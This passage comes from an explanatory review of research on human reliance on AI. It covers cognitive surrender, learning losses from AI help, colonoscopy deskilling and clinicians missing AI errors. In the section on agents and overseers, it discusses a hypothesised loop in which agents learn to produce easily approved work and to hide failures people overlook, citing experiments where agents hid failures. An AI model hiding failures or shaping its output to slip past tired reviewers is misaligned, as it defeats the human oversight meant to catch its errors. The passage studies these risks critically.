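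The 80% figure exaggerates how far people gave up their own judgement, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. People with no chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. That comparison includes questions on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

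In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They answered fewer questions correctly, but there was no clear sign that they became worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They adopted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% among participants who got neither money nor feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, the first group still answered only 45.5% of questions correctly, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

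This fits Berger and colleagues' idea that feedback helps, but the participants received money and feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The result also bears on whether overreliance is separate from misalignment. Both groups used the same chatbot, but one followed wrong answers much less often, so at least part of the cause was people's circumstances. People might also have followed fewer wrong answers if the chatbot had sounded less certain, but Shaw and Nave did not test that.

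People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were generally better at resisting them.

### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", because it can be best to defer to a statistically better system. Their results support this. The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, far more often than most people would accept in a real product. Yet people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those without it. If people had responded the same way to a chatbot with a different error rate, access would have raised their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

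A summary from Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, reaches a harsher conclusion: "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But deference also produced the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right, and the problem was that people deferred almost as readily when it was wrong.

That trade-off may be worthwhile for a single user answering puzzles. It is less attractive where a person is supposed to be the safeguard. A hospital that asks a radiologist to check an AI's reports wants her to catch its errors, and someone who accepts four out of every five wrong answers is a weak check, however much their average score improves. Shaw and Nave's participants were members of the public solving unfamiliar puzzles, so the results don't show whether professionals do better at this in their own field.

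### Why a good team score can hide dependence

These experiments mostly measure how people rely on an AI during a single session, and rarely test whether using it changes them. According to Berger and colleagues, 332 of the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from single-session studies, and all 370 came from laboratory or online settings. The newer analysis of generative AI has a similar gap. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that its estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention.

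Much of the evidence is also old for such a fast-moving field. The 2024 meta-analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, and GPT-4o is well behind current models. The newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of its experiments probably used models that have since been replaced.

As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the ones where the AI did better alone than with people. People are also likely to get the least practice at those tasks, which is the problem Bainbridge saw in automated plants.

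Augmentation could rise because someone is losing a skill. Suppose our radiologist scores 75 alone and 86.6 with the AI. Five years later she still scores 86.6 with it, but only 65 alone. Augmentation has grown from 11.6 to 21.6, while synergy is still 1.6 because it is measured against the better partner's solo score, which was the AI's both times. Unless the hospital also tested her without the AI, it could easily mistake her loss of skill for better teamwork.

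## Whether AI help weakens learning and persistence

Researchers can only tell whether AI help leaves people less able by testing them without it. In the usual experiment, some people work with an AI and others work without one, and then everyone takes the same test without AI. If the former AI users do worse, they may have learned less, or they may have stopped trying. Both matter, because people who depend on AI may be unable to work without it or unwilling to.

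### Three experiments on arithmetic and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Just over half had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and since their pay did not depend on right answers, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

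They repeated the experiment with 667 people, then ran a version in which 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table gives the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
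| Larger fraction experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and another for attention removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions, and its average would have been lower even if the chatbot had done no harm.

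To fix this in the larger experiment, they gave everyone three easy problems without help at the start and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost a source of help. The two groups had similar exclusion rates, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or about one extra missed problem for every six people. A similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems.

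The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the larger fraction experiment, the difference in skipping could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24). The difference was statistically significant in the reading experiment, but that experiment was much smaller, with 168 people after exclusions, and the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

In the fraction experiments, the first of the three test problems was identical to one of the practice problems. People who had worked it out themselves had more reason to remember it than people who had copied the answer, so part of the gap may reflect memory of that problem rather than skill with fractions.

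At the end of the larger experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have done worse because they were less able or less interested to begin with. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the chatbot at all, solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, although neither group had help. The most likely explanation is that people who ignore a free chatbot are better at fractions or keener on them. All these groups did about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but three easy problems are a poor guide to who will manage the hard ones.

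### Practice scores and exam scores

Schools provide a more realistic test. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment that Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths in the ordinary way, a second used an open chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers, and a third used a guided tutor that gave hints instead.

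Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, equivalent to a drop from 60 marks to about 50. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so its hints prevented most or all of the harm, but their much higher practice scores brought no measurable gain in what they could do alone.

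Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults learning a professional skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who had asked the AI conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to do better, but they had again chosen how to use it, so their approach may not have caused the higher scores. With only 52 people, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

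An experiment with logic puzzles suggests that work done with AI help can be a misleading measure of a person's ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked people to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could spend points on help from a simulated AI, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, and the AI never made mistakes. Help required few points in one group and more in another.

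Wu and colleagues used the speed of each of 124 participants in the middle phase to predict how many objects per minute they would place correctly in the final phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6% of the actual rate, for participants who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not.

The randomised comparison is less alarming. In the final phase, the groups were equally accurate whether or not help had been available. People who had been able to buy cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had the option. The cheap help seems to have slowed them somewhat, but they still did better than at the start.

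### When people learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that people do better on their own after using AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) reviewed 20 causal studies relevant to schools and found mixed effects on unassisted performance. By November 2026, an update from Stanford's AI Hub for Education (2026) had identified 52 such studies.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text. Others also had an AI tutor, either throughout or only after ten minutes of reading. All then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, which paid them for each correct answer. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those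 with only the text, enough to lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The researchers had expected students to learn more if they had to read first, but those who did so did not clearly outscore the text-only group.

The better-performing "unrestricted" condition was quite unlike the open chatbot in Turkey. "Unrestricted" refers only to when the tutor was available. Students had no exercises to give the tutor, and they were paid only for what they knew once it was gone. The tutor could explain the textbook, but it could not complete the work for them.

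In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any similar tool, so these students could hand over some of the work. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other, which averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

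Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Only 9% simply had it do the work. The essays by this 9% were rated higher than the comparison group's at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote another essay without AI. This group probably had fewer than ten students, so the result is only a hint that the way people use AI matters.

Some working adults also seem to keep part of what they gain from using AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, some of them using AI, to answer an imaginary boss's email about a business problem, and paid them according to how well they did. When participants then answered follow-up questions without AI, those who had used it did no worse than the others. Among participants with less education,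 those who had used it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. However, the questions were about the same business problem, so they tested understanding and memory of one case more than the ability to solve new problems.

The best-known evidence from a real workplace is a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that introduced an AI to suggest replies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that the AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by much more among novices. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept part of their gain. According to Tsipursky, less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. Unplanned outages are a useful test of what agents learned, but the study covered one kind of work at one firm, and performance during outages is only suggestive evidence of how long agents would keep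 the skill.

Novices do not always keep the gains they make with AI. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, having used it earlier improved the senior lawyers' performance, while the juniors showed no average gain. The juniors' better drafts apparently came more from the AI than from anything they had learned.

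### What separates the two groups of studies

| | What people could hand over | Time before the test | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | The whole exercise | None | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | The whole exercise | Same session | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Less, because it gave hints | Same session | No clear difference |
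| Wu and colleagues | Parts of each puzzle | A short break | Equally accurate, but slower after cheap help |
| Fischer and colleagues | No assignment to hand over | None | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | The essay | None, then a week | Better, then possibly better |
| Cruces and colleagues | The whole email | None | No worse, and slightly better for the less educated |

Much of the difference comes from the task. People learn fractions by working through problems, so a chatbot that solves the problems takes away the practice. Someone reading about supply and demand learns by understanding the text, and an explanation can help with that. The customer-support agents still had to handle each conversation and could see how the customer reacted. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback taught them something that copying a complete solution would not, but adds that nobody has tested this explanation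 directly.

The results also depend on what the comparison group does. In the fraction experiments, people without AI spent the session practising the skill that was tested, and they saw the right solution whenever they made a mistake. A lower score among AI users may therefore mean only that they improved less, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

Incentives probably matter, but they cannot explain everything. Participants in the fractions experiment earned the same whether or not their answers were right, whereas Fischer and colleagues paid students for what they knew at the end. But Wu and colleagues also paid for correct answers in the final phase, and cheap help still slowed people down. None of these experiments varied the reward for learning while keeping everything else the same.

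How people use the AI is the most popular explanation, but most of the evidence for it has the same weakness as the finding about people who asked for direct answers. For example, Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI users did much better in the follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the task, but people who make an effort might have done well anyway. The Turkish experiment provides better evidence because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to get either answers or hints.

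Most of the tests in both groups came immediately after the AI was removed, so the delay before testing does not distinguish the groups. The short delay does limit what either group can show about lasting effects.

### Does the loss last?

Dependence is a lasting state, so a test taken a minute after someone loses a chatbot is a poor measure of it. The person may be annoyed, or may need a little time to get used to working alone again. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that researchers should separately measure how much a tool helps people while they have it and how earlier use affects what they can do later. The later test needs new problems and a delay. By this standard, the fraction, reading and Turkish experiments show a short-term after-effect that may or may not persist. The gains that Fischer and colleagues found may also be short-lived.

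Only a few experiments test people days or weeks after they use AI. *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which students who had studied new material with AI remembered less of it weeks later. This finding is better evidence of a lasting difference than a test in the same session, though it concerns knowledge of one topic and not a general ability to learn. The finding also conflicts with the gain that Contractor and Reyes may have found after a week. One possible reason is study time, because AI can speed up studying, while Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit.

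Following people for longer doesn't establish whether AI help weakens their skills if the study lacks a comparison group. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session, participants judged items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study.

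Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom or a harder set of news items could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not change significantly, but it should have fallen too if people had been losing the skill from week to week. The decline seems more likely to have arisen within sessions, for example from tiredness or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict.

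### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The most worrying long-term evidence comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. In June 2025, Strömberg and colleagues asked the students when they had started using generative AI, and about 80% said they had used it. The study then compared the change in users' marks after they started with the change in non-users' marks over the same period. For example, if two students both score 100 in December and one starts using AI in January, she might score 82 by June while the other scores 102. Her marks have fallen by 18 and his have risen by 2, so the estimated effect is −20.

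After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower, equivalent to a drop from 70 to 56. That is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average student below about 92% of students who did not use AI. The effect looks this large partly because marks averaged over seven to nine subjects vary less between students than marks in one subject. Measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, it is about half as big.

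Nobody assigned students to use AI, so something else could have caused the fall. A student who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop revising at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI had marks that fell this far in six months. If sudden losses of interest were common, they should have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone was using AI. Future users and non-users also had almost identical marks before the users began. These are good replies, but an effect this large needs confirmation elsewhere because the data come from one county and students had to recall when they started using AI.

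The results for entrance exams are less certain. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam. Few students had started that early, and the average loss among all users was only about 7%. Because students sit each exam once, Strömberg and colleagues could not check whether users' results were already falling before they started using AI.

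The loss also seems to be shrinking, perhaps because students or teachers are adapting. Five months of AI use lowered monthly exam marks by around 25% in early 2023 and by around 16% in June 2025. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss on a commercial maths platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less from them in the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. This study also relied on naturally occurring differences, such as whether a problem was easy to give to a chatbot.

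Two long randomised trials of AI tutors had opposite results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and greatly reduced students' activity on the course's online learning system. *One Click Away* followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils who used Khan Academy with an AI tutor that coached them gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in maths. Neither result isolates the AI's effect on students' skills, because grades can reflect participation as well as knowledge, and the Tennessee pupils also practised on Khan Academy.

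The Chinese study comes closest to showing a lasting effect, because students' marks stayed low for as long as the researchers could track them. But most of the students were presumably still using AI for homework, so the study cannot show how quickly they would recover if they stopped, and low marks alone don't establish dependence.

### Why people might learn less

The simplest explanation is lost practice. About 81% of the AI users in the Chinese study finished their homework much faster than even the fastest non-users, got high marks for it, and did badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues infer that these students had AI do the work. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more at the puzzles. After accounting for this, they found that how often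 people asked made no clear difference. People in both studies chose how hard to work, so the results don't establish cause, but the pattern is consistent with practice mattering more than the presence of AI.

The effects of lost practice can also accumulate. A student who never learned to handle fractions will struggle with algebra even if she works hard at it. This may be why exam marks in China fell over several months rather than all at once, though Strömberg and colleagues think students also needed time to learn how to hand their homework over to AI effectively.

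Another possible explanation is that AI changes how long people expect work to take. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that once people have seen a chatbot finish a problem in seconds, spending five minutes on one with pencil and paper feels like too much effort. They then turn to the chatbot sooner, which makes working alone feel even slower. This could explain why former AI users skipped more problems, but the researchers did not ask participants how long a problem should take. Participants might also have skipped problems because they were irritated at losing the chatbot. The larger fraction experiment found no clear difference in skipping, so the effect may be weaker than the other two experiments suggest.

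The same paper proposes that people who rarely work alone don't know their own abilities well. Someone who has never struggled through a problem doesn't find out that she can, so she gives up early. She might instead overestimate herself, since Shaw and Nave found that people with access to a chatbot felt more confident even when many of its answers were wrong. Using AI may teach people how much it helps them, though that is different from knowing what they can do without it. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had helped or would have helped their test scores. Those who had used it came close to the true figure, while those who hadn't used it guessed too high.

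### What brain studies add

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they wrote essays. According to Strömberg and colleagues, people who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions as they worked and had more difficulty recalling their own arguments. The sample was small. The weaker connections also don't show that people lost any ability, because a brain should be less active when a machine is doing some of the work. The recall result is better evidence about learning, though it covers only how well people remembered those particular essays. In the last session of the study, which ran for about four months, earlier ChatGPT users wrote without any tool, and their brain connections were still weaker. This is only weak evidence of a lasting effect, because just 18 people completed that session and not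 all of them had used ChatGPT before.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a 2026 University College London study that did not involve AI. Scarampi and colleagues scanned the brains of 36 young adults as they looked at sets of pictures. After each set, participants learned that they should remember the pictures for a test, that they could forget them, or that they would get a reminder during the test. The researchers trained a computer model to distinguish remembering from forgetting in the scans. When people expected a reminder, the model classified 76% of the scans as forgetting. The trace of the pictures in the brain then faded until the researchers could no longer detect it.

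This supports the idea that people store less information when they expect to be able to look it up, which behavioural experiments have also found. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports that people who relied more on the screen copied patterns faster but remembered them less well afterwards, especially if they didn't know a memory test was coming.

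Scarampi and colleagues regard this kind of forgetting as sensible, since memory is limited and people don't need to remember what a reliable reminder will tell them. They also found that a little activity remained after people expected a reminder, and suggest that people may keep some trace to check whether the reminder is right. But remembering a picture for a few moments is very different from learning algebra, and the experiment doesn't show whether people give up sooner or misjudge their own ability.

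## Whether people keep the skill to check AI

Human oversight requires people to notice an AI's mistakes while it is running. Tests with the AI switched off measure a different skill, which is whether people can work alone. If dependence makes people worse at noticing mistakes, it weakens one of the main safeguards against misaligned AI, even if dependence and misalignment have different causes.

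### How agents could wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps. Suppose a software developer tells an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. The agent runs commands and stops to ask her for permission along the way. By the fortieth request of the afternoon, she is clicking "approve" without reading. After a year of this, she has written very little database code herself, so she might not recognise a faulty command even if she did read it.

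The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more plans, commands and files than a person can review. | How agents work, and studies of people using them |
| Overseers tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely. | Users' own reports, among other sources |
| Long use of AI weakens the skills that checking requires. | Studies of other kinds of work, such as essay writing |
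| Overseers fall back on unreliable shortcuts. | Studies of chatbot users and of developers with coding agents |
| Companies train agents on the approvals, so agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve. | Reasoning only. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". |
| Agents learn which failures people overlook. | Experiments in which agents hid failures, though not by predicting what a person would check |

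The evidence that reviewers take shortcuts is the most specific to agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both assumptions can be wrong. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so a reviewer needs to check how the agent reached its output as well as the output itself.

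This research shows that people check agents badly, but not that they used to check better. A developer who skims a plan in her first week with an agent hasn't lost any skill yet. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after months of the work. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how people's abilities decline in different workplaces.

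The feedback loop matters most to the dispute over misalignment because it would make dependence a cause of misalignment rather than a result of it. Suppose a tired overseer reads a well-written summary and approves a plan that skips a backup, which an alert overseer would have sent back. If the company counts that approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Nobody has observed this whole loop. In an experiment in *Who's in Charge?*, the preference model did not favour disempowering answers, so training of this kind doesn't always go wrong, but the experiment did not involve tired people approving an agent's work.

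Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already under way. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. To the objection that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that nobody has demonstrated alignment that good and that current safety rules rely on oversight.

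### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The paper compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

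Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did on days without it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, raises several objections to the study. The patients before and after were different people, and statistical adjustment probably did not remove every relevant difference. The study included only nineteen doctors. It also had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when doctors do most of their searching.

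The missing times are a bigger problem because the doctors had become much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors hurried, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

Other measures in the study did not clearly fall. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. According to Margondai and colleagues, critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is partly convincing, but advanced adenomas are rare, and a doctor who searched less carefully would probably miss small growths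 first.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. If they had lost only the ability to work alone, the AI should have brought them back to at least their old level. Something may have lowered detection on every day, such as the heavier workload or a change in the patients. The doctors may also have searched less carefully even with the AI on, or the difference may be chance.

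The fall was also uneven. Among the five women in the group, detection without AI dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. With an AI to help detect growths, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work "hypothesis-generating".

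### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
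|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues had accounted for differences between patients.

One suggested explanation is that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days. On this account, any such effect would be a habit and might fade once the AI is permanently removed.

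A study in Japan makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors kept moving between working with and without it, much as in Poland. Across 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had already been good at it got better.

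Neither study rules out a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error for this group also includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. In Japan, three years of ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skills and hidden a loss. In a *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in their methods and populations to allow firm conclusions.

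If the Polish result is real, lost attention is a more likely cause than lost skill. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten how an adenoma looks in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was marking growths. A doctor who has got out of the habit of searching can presumably start again, so this would be a milder problem than deskilling, although the result is the same for a patient examined on a day without AI.

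### Accountants and pilots

Longer exposure to automation gives people more time to forget how to do the work themselves. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team examined accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. By the time the accountants lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

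These accountants come closer to dependence in the strict sense than anyone in the colonoscopy studies. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they lost skill by relying on a system that nobody had trained on users' approval. But this was one group of workers, and Lenharo doesn't mention a comparison group, how quickly the accountants relearned the tasks, or whether they had become worse at spotting the system's mistakes. They probably had, since an accountant who no longer knows how to work out a figure has little to check it against.

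Research on airline pilots separates the skills of doing a job from the skills of supervising it. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and others, which found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Pilots' minds also wandered more. But the evidence on manual skills is mixed. In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

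The cognitive finding matters more for oversight. Someone who supervises an AI has to notice when something is wrong and work out what it is. A pilot's ability to land by hand is little help if he hasn't noticed the autopilot is following the wrong course. Some people may therefore pass a test of whether they can still do the job themselves, even though they can no longer supervise a machine doing it.

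### Do professionals catch the AI's mistakes?

The most direct way to test whether people can still check AI is to give professionals AI advice that contains deliberate errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), describes one such experiment, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

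Experience offers some protection against AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. This is some of the best evidence that checking an AI depends on skill in the task itself. But it compares different people, so it doesn't show how many more errors a senior radiologist would miss if her own skill declined.

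Chatbots can mislead doctors too, even those who have learned about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Physicians who had all been trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians with the faulty advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The newsletter puts the reduction at 14 points, not the plain difference of 11.6, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other factors.

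That average probably understates the harm, because half of the first group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. But the comparison group got good advice from the chatbot on those cases, so some of the gap may come from help the first group didn't get. The trial therefore cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

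Other experiments have compared people's performance with and without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Tsim and colleagues report that medical students who read misleading AI explanations also did worse than students who read none, and that their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Misplaced confidence is a problem for oversight because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to ask a colleague.

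Doctors can also be misled while checking a model's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer 92% of the time. Those who thought a source supported the model kept their own answer only 35% of the time.

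Supporting sources also made the physicians more willing to accept correct advice, which they did 77% of the time instead of 34%, so the citations persuaded them whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, these physicians had looked at the evidence, as overseers are supposed to, and most of them gave up the right answer.

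Explanations are no more reliable as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

All these trials used artificial cases or simulated tasks, so participants could not harm a patient. Errors were also far more common than in most real products, which could make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, where a long run of correct answers encourages people to stop checking. More importantly for dependence, the trials tested people at a single point in time. They show that professionals miss many of an AI's errors, but not whether using AI has made them miss more.

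### Who relies on these tools

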